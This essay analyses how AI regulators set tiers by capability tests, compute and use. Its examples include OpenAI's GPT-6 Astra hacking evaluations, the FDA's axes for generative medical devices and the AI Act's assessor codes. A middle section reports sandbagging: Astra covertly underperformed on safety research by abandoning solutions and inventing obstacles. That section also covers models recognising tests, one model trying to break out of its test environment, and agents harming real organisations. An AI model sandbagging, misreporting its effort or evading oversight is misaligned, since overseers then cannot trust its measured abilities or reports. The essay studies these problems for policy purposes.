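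On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model two days later, at first limiting its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. For everyone else, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that could stop its work.

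The trigger therefore changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI decided how much had to change. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new requirements and continued other work under stricter controls. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on when the new requirements met the Critical standard, which OpenAI also judged.

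### The Zero Energy test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since supplied an outside check. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

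| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, at least on this network. If the true rate were below about 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The two Astra models also went beyond known techniques: they formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before.

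Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions, several of which made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold, though they had no passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in but less to search.

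AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model might get further with more time or better tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, too, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. But another test also found a large gap between the two generations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

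### Did the architecture change?

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the capability of OpenAI's best model changed greatly in about two months. If the architecture stayed the same, that would support critics of technical triggers, but the public record does not establish that it did. The account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning and mentions no architectural change. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and work on alignment. But companies rarely publish their architectures, and The Information's report that Astra had a new one may be correct.

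Successive versions of one model are better evidence. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an earlier and easier AISI network, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the first version. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also solved an industrial control network that no earlier model had solved, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

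GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both accept open-ended input and work as agents. Current laws and bills use these features as triggers, but a rule based on either one would have put the two models in the same tier, whatever happened inside Astra. A trigger for architectures that reason without text might have separated them, if the press report is right, but it would have been an indirect way to detect hacking skill.

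### Capability tests in Washington

The American government also uses measured capability as a trigger. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, developers of models that the government's classified hacking test identifies would voluntarily give it access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It is hard to call the scheme voluntary when the government can take a product off the market for almost three weeks.

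These episodes provide little evidence of how well a capability threshold works, because officials probably did not base their decisions on one. The White House did not finalise its testing framework until August, so no settled threshold under the order existed in June. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, so officials may draw their line lower than the company does, or they may have had other concerns.

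There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train on them, deliberately or not, and a detailed hacking test might help attackers. But a government could publish the level that a model must reach, with a description of the skills involved and the consequences of having them, without revealing any questions. Until it does, developers cannot plan for the threshold.

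### Low scores and the developer's choices

Even if the threshold were public, a model's score would depend on how many attempts it had, how many tokens it could use, which tools it had and whether its refusals were switched off. The first version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, a 32-step test, in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, and AISI noted that more computation might have taken it further, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability for the same reason.

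Scores can also be too high. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a model saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made inside the target system. A tester who doesn't reset the network between runs would credit the second model with the first one's work.

A developer that wants to avoid a tier can choose test conditions that lower the model's score. Suppose a rule applies to any model that solves at least 10 of 20 hacking challenges. With a budget of one million tokens for each challenge, a model solves six. With 50 million, it solves 13. The developer reports the six, and the model stays in the lower tier, though its weights are the same in both tests. The developer could also lower the score by leaving the model's refusals on or using last year's tools. None of this makes the model less dangerous in the hands of someone with a larger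 budget.

Another form of avoidance would be harmless: if a developer removed a model's ability to attack computers, the lower score would be correct. Cases between the two are harder to judge. For example, a developer might use training to remove the particular techniques in the test, and the model might then fail the test but still be able to use others that work just as well.

A regulator can prevent the crudest tricks by specifying a minimum testing effort. OpenAI already promises in its framework to test a version that hardly ever refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available tools. Running costs are not a serious obstacle, since twelve runs on Zero Energy at the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. Good test environments are much more expensive, and they become too easy as models improve. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but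 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. RAND also thinks the best models may be close to solving all the standard hacking exercises. A test that every leading model passes can still show that they are above one threshold, but a regulator needs a harder test to see which of them have reached the next.

Nothing in the Astra case suggests that OpenAI understated its results, since it gave its own model the worst rating available. But a company also decides what follows from a rating, and the framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but a legal tier would not normally become less strict because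 another company had ignored it.

### When the model distorts the result

An honest developer can still get a misleading score if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Using an outside evaluator does not solve this problem, because the evaluator would be testing the same model.

When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure does not show that the suspicion changed what the model did, still less that the model hid an ability. It also doesn't measure how well the model can tell a test from ordinary work, because that depends on how often it has the same suspicion when the work is real. If it also suspected a test in 90% of real tasks, the suspicion would carry little information, but if it did so in only 2%,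 the model could reliably behave well when tested and differently afterwards. AISI was also testing conduct rather than capability, and a model can know that a hacking exercise is artificial and still try hard to succeed at it.

OpenAI has found direct evidence of poor effort, reporting in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

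So the wording around a task can lower a model's measured performance by more than a third. The model was capable of at least the 16% result, and anyone who saw only the safety version would have underestimated it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. Some of those doubts were reasonable, since the work included teaching other models to evade monitors. The experiment does not show Astra hiding a dangerous skill to escape a stricter tier, because these were research tasks and a model trying to look harmless would be unlikely to have scored 100% on ExploitBench.

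The system card also reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when OpenAI told it to. This shows that the model can do so under instruction, but not how often a model would do so unprompted in a test of hacking or biology. Together, the findings give regulators good reason to distrust a low score from a very capable model. They are not evidence that any released model has a hidden ability to do catastrophic harm, but the lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring when deliberate underperformance is hard to detect.

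### Outside testers, margins and earlier tests

Independent testing is the best way to keep developers from gaming the results. An outside team can choose its own tasks and budget, and it loses nothing if the model is placed in a higher tier. But the team needs access that only the developer can give, including access to a version of the model without safeguards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI arranges outside capability tests only when it decides that a release warrants them and when testing is "available and feasible".

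Good outside testers are also scarce, and their work is risky. In the AISI hacking test that reached real systems, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The pause that followed at AISI was still in force when OpenAI released Astra, and AISI published its Zero Energy results three months after the release. A law requiring outside testing would have to fund enough testers to avoid such delays, and secure places for them to work.

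Testers need other remedies when the model itself distorts the result. They can present the same task under several descriptions and count the best result, or briefly train the model on similar tasks, which rewards it for doing well. If they suspect that a model is holding back, OpenAI's framework suggests assuming a cautious upper estimate of its ability. A tester who saw Astra's 10% and knew of the gap might use 16% or more. But nobody knows whether a correction from coding tasks would suit a biology test, so any such figure is partly guesswork.

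A safety margin covers some of this uncertainty, along with honest mistakes. The stricter duties begin when a model comes close to the dangerous level, or when the developer cannot rule out that it has reached it. OpenAI took this approach with Astra in August. The margin has to be wide. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so a margin of a few percentage points would have given no warning. A wide margin will also catch some models that could never have done serious harm, which is easier to accept if the first duties are further testing and better security.

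Timing remains a weakness, because some duties should start before there is a finished model to test. Once a compute threshold has flagged a training run, developers can test saved versions of the model as the run proceeds. OpenAI's framework provides for this where the company foresees severe risk during development. A test halfway through limits how long a dangerous ability can go unnoticed, but it cannot show what abilities the rest of the training will add.

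### Capability and the likelihood of harm

Suppose a regulator had perfect tests. It would know what each model can do and still not know how much harm to expect. That also depends on who can use the model, whether it complies with them, what stands in their way and how well the targets defend themselves. For hacking, a rough count is

successful attacks = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × success rate

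In an invented comparison, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with each of two models:

| | Strong model, sold as a monitored service | Weaker model, free to download |
|---|---|---|
| Share that get past the safeguards | 2% | 100% |
| Success rate of those attempts | 80% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 16 | 200 |

A capability trigger would put only the strong model in the strict tier, although the weaker one enables more than twelve times as many attacks. The trigger may still rank their worst cases correctly, because the strong model might break into a power company and the weaker one only into small firms. But it ranks the models by the most they could do rather than by expected harm.

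A model's inclinations also matter, and they do not follow its skill. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which agents given a very hard task could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests. Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. OpenAI has since added to the system card that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

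Safeguards can also reduce harm without changing capability. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If a tier depended only on what a model can do, OpenAI could not lower Astra's tier through that improvement. Companies avoid this problem in their own frameworks by using capability to decide how strong the safeguards must be, then judging the safeguards separately before release.

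Such protection lasts only while the ability is rare. Open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's monitors, trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI warns that past gaps may not predict how soon open models will match the latest gains. If a seven-month gap held for Zero Energy, people could download in the spring of 2027 a model able to break into that network, and OpenAI's vetting of its customers would not stop them.

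## Using technical features to choose the checks

A regulator can set a system's tier by what the system is for, or by how much harm a mistake would do, and then use technical features to decide who should test it, how, and how often. The FDA is considering this kind of arrangement for medical devices built on generative AI. The EU added technology codes to the AI Act in July 2026 for a similar purpose, and an international report on safety equipment combines both kinds of criteria in a single grid.

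### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), as it was after the agency's 2019 paper on adaptive algorithms.

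Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the FDA's concerns about generative devices: they can accept open-ended input, give variable outputs, perform several subtasks and change over time, for instance when someone updates the model, the prompts or the way the device retrieves documents. A regulator could have made any of these features a trigger, but the FDA suggests judging each function by how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

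Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the first axis. A device may give information without directing anyone, such as a score for a patient's future risk of heart disease. It may direct an action, such as by strongly recommending emergency care. It may act under a clinician's supervision, or it may act on its own. The second axis runs from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the device is equally independent in both cases.

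The device's behaviour matters more than its label. A directive answer is still just as directive with "talk to your doctor" added. A chatbot may start with general information and end by telling the patient what to do, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations as well as single answers. Functions for patients may rank higher than functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

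In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory consultant observes that the axes resemble the usual method for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The match is close but not exact, and the gap explains why technical features still matter. A rough count of the errors that reach patients is

harmful errors = outputs × error rate × share that nobody catches

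Suppose a device makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 1% are wrong. If a clinician checks them all and catches 90% of the mistakes, 10 get through. If the device acts alone, all 100 do. The first axis concerns the share of mistakes that nobody catches, and the second concerns how much harm each one does. Neither axis covers the 1% error rate, which testers have to measure. Open-ended input, variable outputs and later changes all make it harder to measure.

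The FDA has not said what would follow from a given position on the axes. Covington notes that the paper doesn't link the axes to the agency's three existing device classes or specify how much scrutiny each region would bring.

### Testing a device somewhat like a doctor

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach for generative devices, similar to how new doctors are assessed. Medical schools and licensing boards test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills, and then experienced doctors supervise the new doctor's work.

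The first stage is benchmarking, which is done without patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in the most detail. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, so it gains from interest in the subject, but its description agrees with those of the law firms. The FDA's paper proposes ten elements, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and working equally well for people with different accents. Too much caution is also a failure, because a device that sends everyone to hospital or refuses reasonable questions does harm too.

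The FDA doesn't arrange its checks by technical feature, but many of them match one:

| Feature | Checks before release | Checks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended input | Rephrased questions, long conversations, attempts to lure the device outside its approved task | Clinicians review a sample of real conversations |
| Variable output | The same question many times | The original tests again, at intervals |
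| Change over time | A record of the first results, as a baseline | The original tests after a change, and a watch for declining performance |
| Acting through tools | Whether the device notices a tool's errors and stops for approval before an irreversible step | Still an open question |

The tests would apply to the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just to the underlying model. The people who grade the answers should be independent of the device's maker and the model's developer. This would also apply to a language model used as a grader, which might otherwise share the device's mistakes and mark them as correct.

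The second stage is clinical confirmation, which a maker can do in five ways. It can run the device on old patient records, or on live cases with the device's answers hidden from the people giving care (shadow deployment). It can also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's work on real cases, or run a clinical study that follows patients forward in time. The FDA says that not every device would need such a study. Since many medical questions have no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It also asks how many cases a test would need, which is hard to answer when users can type anything.

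### Moving evidence from before release to after it

The FDA's most consequential question is whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. It also acknowledges that the exchange would save money for makers, who are its customers.

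The argument about unpredictable failures is good, but monitoring by sample can be very slow. Suppose a device has 60,000 conversations a month and one in 2,000 contains a harmful mistake, which makes 30 a month. If clinicians review 300 randomly chosen conversations a month and recognise every mistake they see, they have about a 14% chance of finding at least one in any month. For a 95% chance, they need to review about 6,000 conversations, which takes 20 months, and by then the device will have made about 600 harmful mistakes.

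That may be tolerable for a device that recommends creams for a rash, but with one that adjusts insulin, patients would bear the harm from its errors while the evidence was collected. Shadow deployment gives much of the same information about real questions without exposing anyone to the answers, so it makes sense to use it first where errors would have severe consequences. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre accepted the idea of this exchange in earlier guidance on benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

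The company that supplies a device's language model may change the model a great deal while the device's maker changes nothing. The FDA's earlier work on adaptive algorithms hardly addressed this change control problem. The agency's options range from a note in the maker's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect, and a predetermined change control plan could cover some cases in between. In 2024, Innolitics suggested that makers rerun their tests every night to catch a supplier's unannounced update. This would detect a large change within a day, but only in the abilities that the tests measure.

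The FDA also proposes a voluntary confidential file in which a developer would describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Medical device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Developers have little incentive to disclose any of this, as the agency recognises, because a device maker is a small customer for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

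The FDA asks whether agents need extra tests or oversight, but it proposes no separate framework for them. Arnold & Porter lists the agency's concerns as autonomous action over several steps, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for a person to review the work. An agent's independence would already place it higher on the first axis. Its tools would then determine which tests it needs, such as a test of whether it detects a wrong patient's record returned by a pharmacy database.

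### What the commenters wanted

RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's comments, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), are among the most detailed on the axes. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, supports using the axes to guide risk management and evidence gathering, but not as a new classification system or as an automatic way to determine how the FDA reviews a device. It also objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it, since a tool that prepares a patient for next month's appointment differs greatly from one that changes today's dose.

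The advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association also endorsed the axes, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026). It urged the FDA to regulate devices by clinical function, not by the presence of generative AI. It also wants the agency to compare a device with the care its patients would realistically get, which in some rural areas means a wait of several months or no care at all. This is a fair point about benefits that the two axes don't cover, because they count the harm from a wrong answer but not the harm from having nobody to ask. But the comparison could also be used to justify giving poorer patients a worse device.

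Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups of healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The groups have an obvious interest in placing responsibility on the makers, and hospitals know some things that makers do not, such as which patients actually use the device.

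These divisions are older than the paper. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, described a similar split over the agency's powers. The trade association AdvaMed thought they were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the routes to authorisation needed updating.

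### Technology codes for assessors in the AI Act

The EU has already made law of a smaller version of the idea. The European Union's Digital Omnibus added an Annex XIV to the AI Act, with codes for notified bodies, the outside assessors. A body must use the codes when it applies for designation, and it may assess only the types of system that its designation covers. Eleven codes identify the product law that applies and three identify kinds of biometric system. The other eight describe the technology:

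| Code | Technology |
|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
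| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

A body that wanted to assess software that looks for tumours in X-rays would presumably apply for the medical device code and the image code. If the maker replaced the software's classifier with a generative model that writes a full report, the product would stay in the same tier with the same legal duties. But the maker would need an assessor with the generative code, because checking free text takes different skills from checking a yes-or-no answer.

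The codes share some of the vagueness that makes technical features poor triggers. The annex doesn't say when a system must learn from its environment to fall under AIH 0205, so it is unclear whether the code covers a warehouse robot that learned by trial and error in a simulator and was then locked. The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" in the machinery regulation leaves the same doubt. The last code is for technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI", but most current agents use general-purpose models and so also fit AIH 0301.

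A mistake here is less serious than a mistake about the tier, because the system still gets an outside assessment. A body that knows language models but not tools might overlook the dangerous part of an agent, but an authority could prevent that by requiring both codes.

The annex also has a narrow reach. Its codes don't affect most systems with a high-risk use, such as hiring software, because those systems need no outside assessor. The product codes start at the second entry on the Act's list because the Omnibus removed the first, machinery. Under a transitional rule, bodies that already assess other listed products may assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, until late January 2028. The high-risk duties for those products start about six months later, so the bodies must obtain their new designations before most of the assessment work begins.

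### A grid for safety equipment

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that two international standards organisations published in January 2024, deals with AI and functional safety. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system working correctly. The report crosses levels of use with classes of technology. In the case of a metal press, the levels look like this:

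| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions in the safety system | A camera stops the press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | A program checks whether the camera's lens is dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A model drafts code for the controller |
| C | Has no safety function, but can affect one indirectly | A scheduling program makes people reach into the press more often |
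| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A program on a separate computer orders spare parts |

The classes depend on what engineers can demonstrate about the technology. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify and which together provide the necessary evidence. In Class III, nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods. A short decision tree that a person can read might be in Class I, and a locked neural network that detects hands might be in Class II if its makers can test it thoroughly enough. A network that rewrites itself on the factory floor would be a candidate for Class III.

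At level D, the report suggests no special requirements for the AI, whatever its class. At level A1, a Class II system needs additional evidence, and for Class III the report offers no accepted way to reduce the risk sufficiently. So the technology can in effect rule out a use, as well as determine the checks. It rules out a use only because no check exists, which is a better reason than the name of a technique. If someone invents a way to verify networks that keep learning, those networks can move into Class II without changes to the scheme.

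Assigning a class takes expert judgement, and manufacturers have a strong incentive to prefer Class II to Class III. As a technical report, the document also contains information rather than requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples in three parts. Companies could then claim to conform to it, and inspectors could check those claims against its requirements.

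### Six systems under every trigger

Six invented systems show how much the choice of trigger matters:

- **A debt calculator** averages people's yearly income over fortnights, as Robodebt did, and issues a demand if they don't reply. People wrote all its rules.
- **A credit model** learned from old loans. It is locked, reads 15 fixed fields and rejects applicants below a cut-off.
- **A recommender** chooses videos. Its weights change every hour in response to clicks, and nobody tests the new version.
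- **A medical chatbot** tells patients whether to go to hospital. It runs at a temperature of zero on a locked, medium-sized model.
- **A frontier agent** has a browser and a command line. Its model took 10^27 operations to train, and its terms exclude every high-risk use.
- **A distilled model** learned from a frontier model's answers. Its own training took 6 × 10^23 operations, and anyone can download it. It is good at hacking.

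The last row of the table applies the FDA's two axes outside medicine, which the FDA itself has not proposed.

| Trigger | Debt calculator | Credit model | Recommender | Medical chatbot | Frontier agent | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | No | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Random sampling | No | No | No | No | Yes | User decides |
| Open-ended input | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
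| Several steps with tools | No | No | No | No | Yes | Only if a user adds tools |
| Training compute above 10^25 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Only if the teacher's training counts |
| Intended use (AI Act) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Measured hacking capability | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence and consequence | High | High | Low | High | Depends on permissions | Unknown |

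Only the last row covers the debt calculator. The AI Act lists reclaiming public benefits as a high-risk use, but it excludes formulas that people wrote themselves.

The bank could exploit the same gap by copying the main patterns from its credit model into a table of points and presenting the table as a manager's own rules. Applicants would get much the same decisions, with the same biases. An authority could object only if it learned where the points came from.

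The recommender is the only one of the six systems that anyone would call a learning system, and it is probably the least dangerous. As with Cursor's coding model, switching from constant updates to separate releases could keep it out of the tier under a narrow definition without making it safer. The two axes may understate its risk, though, because they measure how bad one mistake is and not how many people it reaches. EU law partly addresses this gap through separate duties for very large online platforms. Under the Omnibus, the examination of AI built into those platforms starts with the risk assessments they already carry out.

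The sampling trigger gives the odd result for the medical chatbot, because raising the temperature from 0 to 0.1 would make the chatbot a random sampler even though it would usually choose the same words as before. The maker could also replace the text box with a form with one large "symptoms" field, which would look less open-ended but accept the same text. Calling the chatbot a wellness guide might help the maker under a trigger based on the label, but not under the FDA's approach.

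The agent and the distilled model differ in the compute row but match in the capability row, and a criminal would care about the capability. The developer of the distilled model could buy its training answers from a third party, or report a hacking test with a very small budget. The agent's seller could offer the model and the tools as separate products. Each of these steps would change a "yes" to a "no" in some row without making an attack harder.

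The two axes work only for a system with a known operator. They can't be applied to a file that anyone can download, because nobody has yet decided what it will control. A regulator that used the axes for deployed systems and measured capability for general-purpose models would flag five of the six cases, all but the recommender, provided that it treated an agent with a command line as highly independent. Because the six cases are invented, they can show which disagreements are possible, but not how common they are.

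Technical features become more useful once the tier is settled:

| System | What affects testing | Check that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Debt calculator | Simple rules that anyone can read | Compare its results with payslips from people in irregular work |
| Credit model | Locked, with fixed fields | Test each version once, then watch whether new applicants differ from the old ones |
| Recommender | Changes every hour | Test automatically before each release, and keep the old version if the new one fails |
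| Medical chatbot | Open-ended input | Rephrase questions, hold long conversations and repeat runs, because answers can vary even at temperature zero |
| Frontier agent | Tools and outside documents | Attack it with hidden instructions in a sealed environment, and compare its permissions with its logs |
| Distilled model | Nobody can monitor or recall it | Test it without safeguards, and again after cheap further training |

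This approach also gives companies less incentive to redesign products to avoid checks. If the chatbot's maker raises the temperature to 0.1, the tier stays the same and the testers repeat each question a few more times. A company might redesign a product to avoid a £200,000 assessment, but probably not to avoid £2,000 of extra test runs. The incentive returns where a feature triggers an expensive check, such as testing an agent in a sealed environment, or where few assessors have the right code and the wait is long.

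### More boxes, more arguments

Combined schemes are complicated, and each added question gives companies something else to dispute. If a regulator combined the four positions on the FDA's first axis with three levels of consequence and the AI Act's eight technology codes, it would have 96 combinations (4 × 3 × 8). A large company can pay lawyers to dispute its product's classification on all three, while a small one may not be able to work out where its product belongs.

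The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar complaint about the two axes alone. It says the line between informing and directing is not obvious, so two makers could describe similar devices differently and two reviewers could disagree about both. It also fears that a small difference in description could bring a much larger burden, which would encourage makers to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. Every other trigger has the same weakness, and the Chamber is right that a grid does not remove it.

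Still, classification is less difficult than the number of combinations suggests, because some disputes matter less than others. A dispute about consequences can determine whether a product needs an outside assessor, while a dispute about the technology determines which tests the assessor runs. If the technology is hard to classify, the assessor can often run both sets of tests. The regulator can also ask about consequences first, which avoids some disputes about technology, since a system whose mistakes are trivial needs no technology code.

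Using a single trigger does not prevent disputes either. The dispute over what counts as "self-evolving behaviour" in the machinery regulation has serious consequences because the answer alone determines whether a machine needs an outside assessment.

The Chamber proposes worked examples, objective criteria for each axis, and requirements that rise gradually with risk. The first two would help everyone. Gradual requirements would give companies less reason to keep their systems just below a threshold, but "proportionate" testing is vaguer than a fixed list, so an inspector would find it harder to show that a company did too little. A regulator could keep a fixed threshold for the one yes-or-no decision, whether an outsider must assess the system, and let the amount of testing rise gradually on either side of it.
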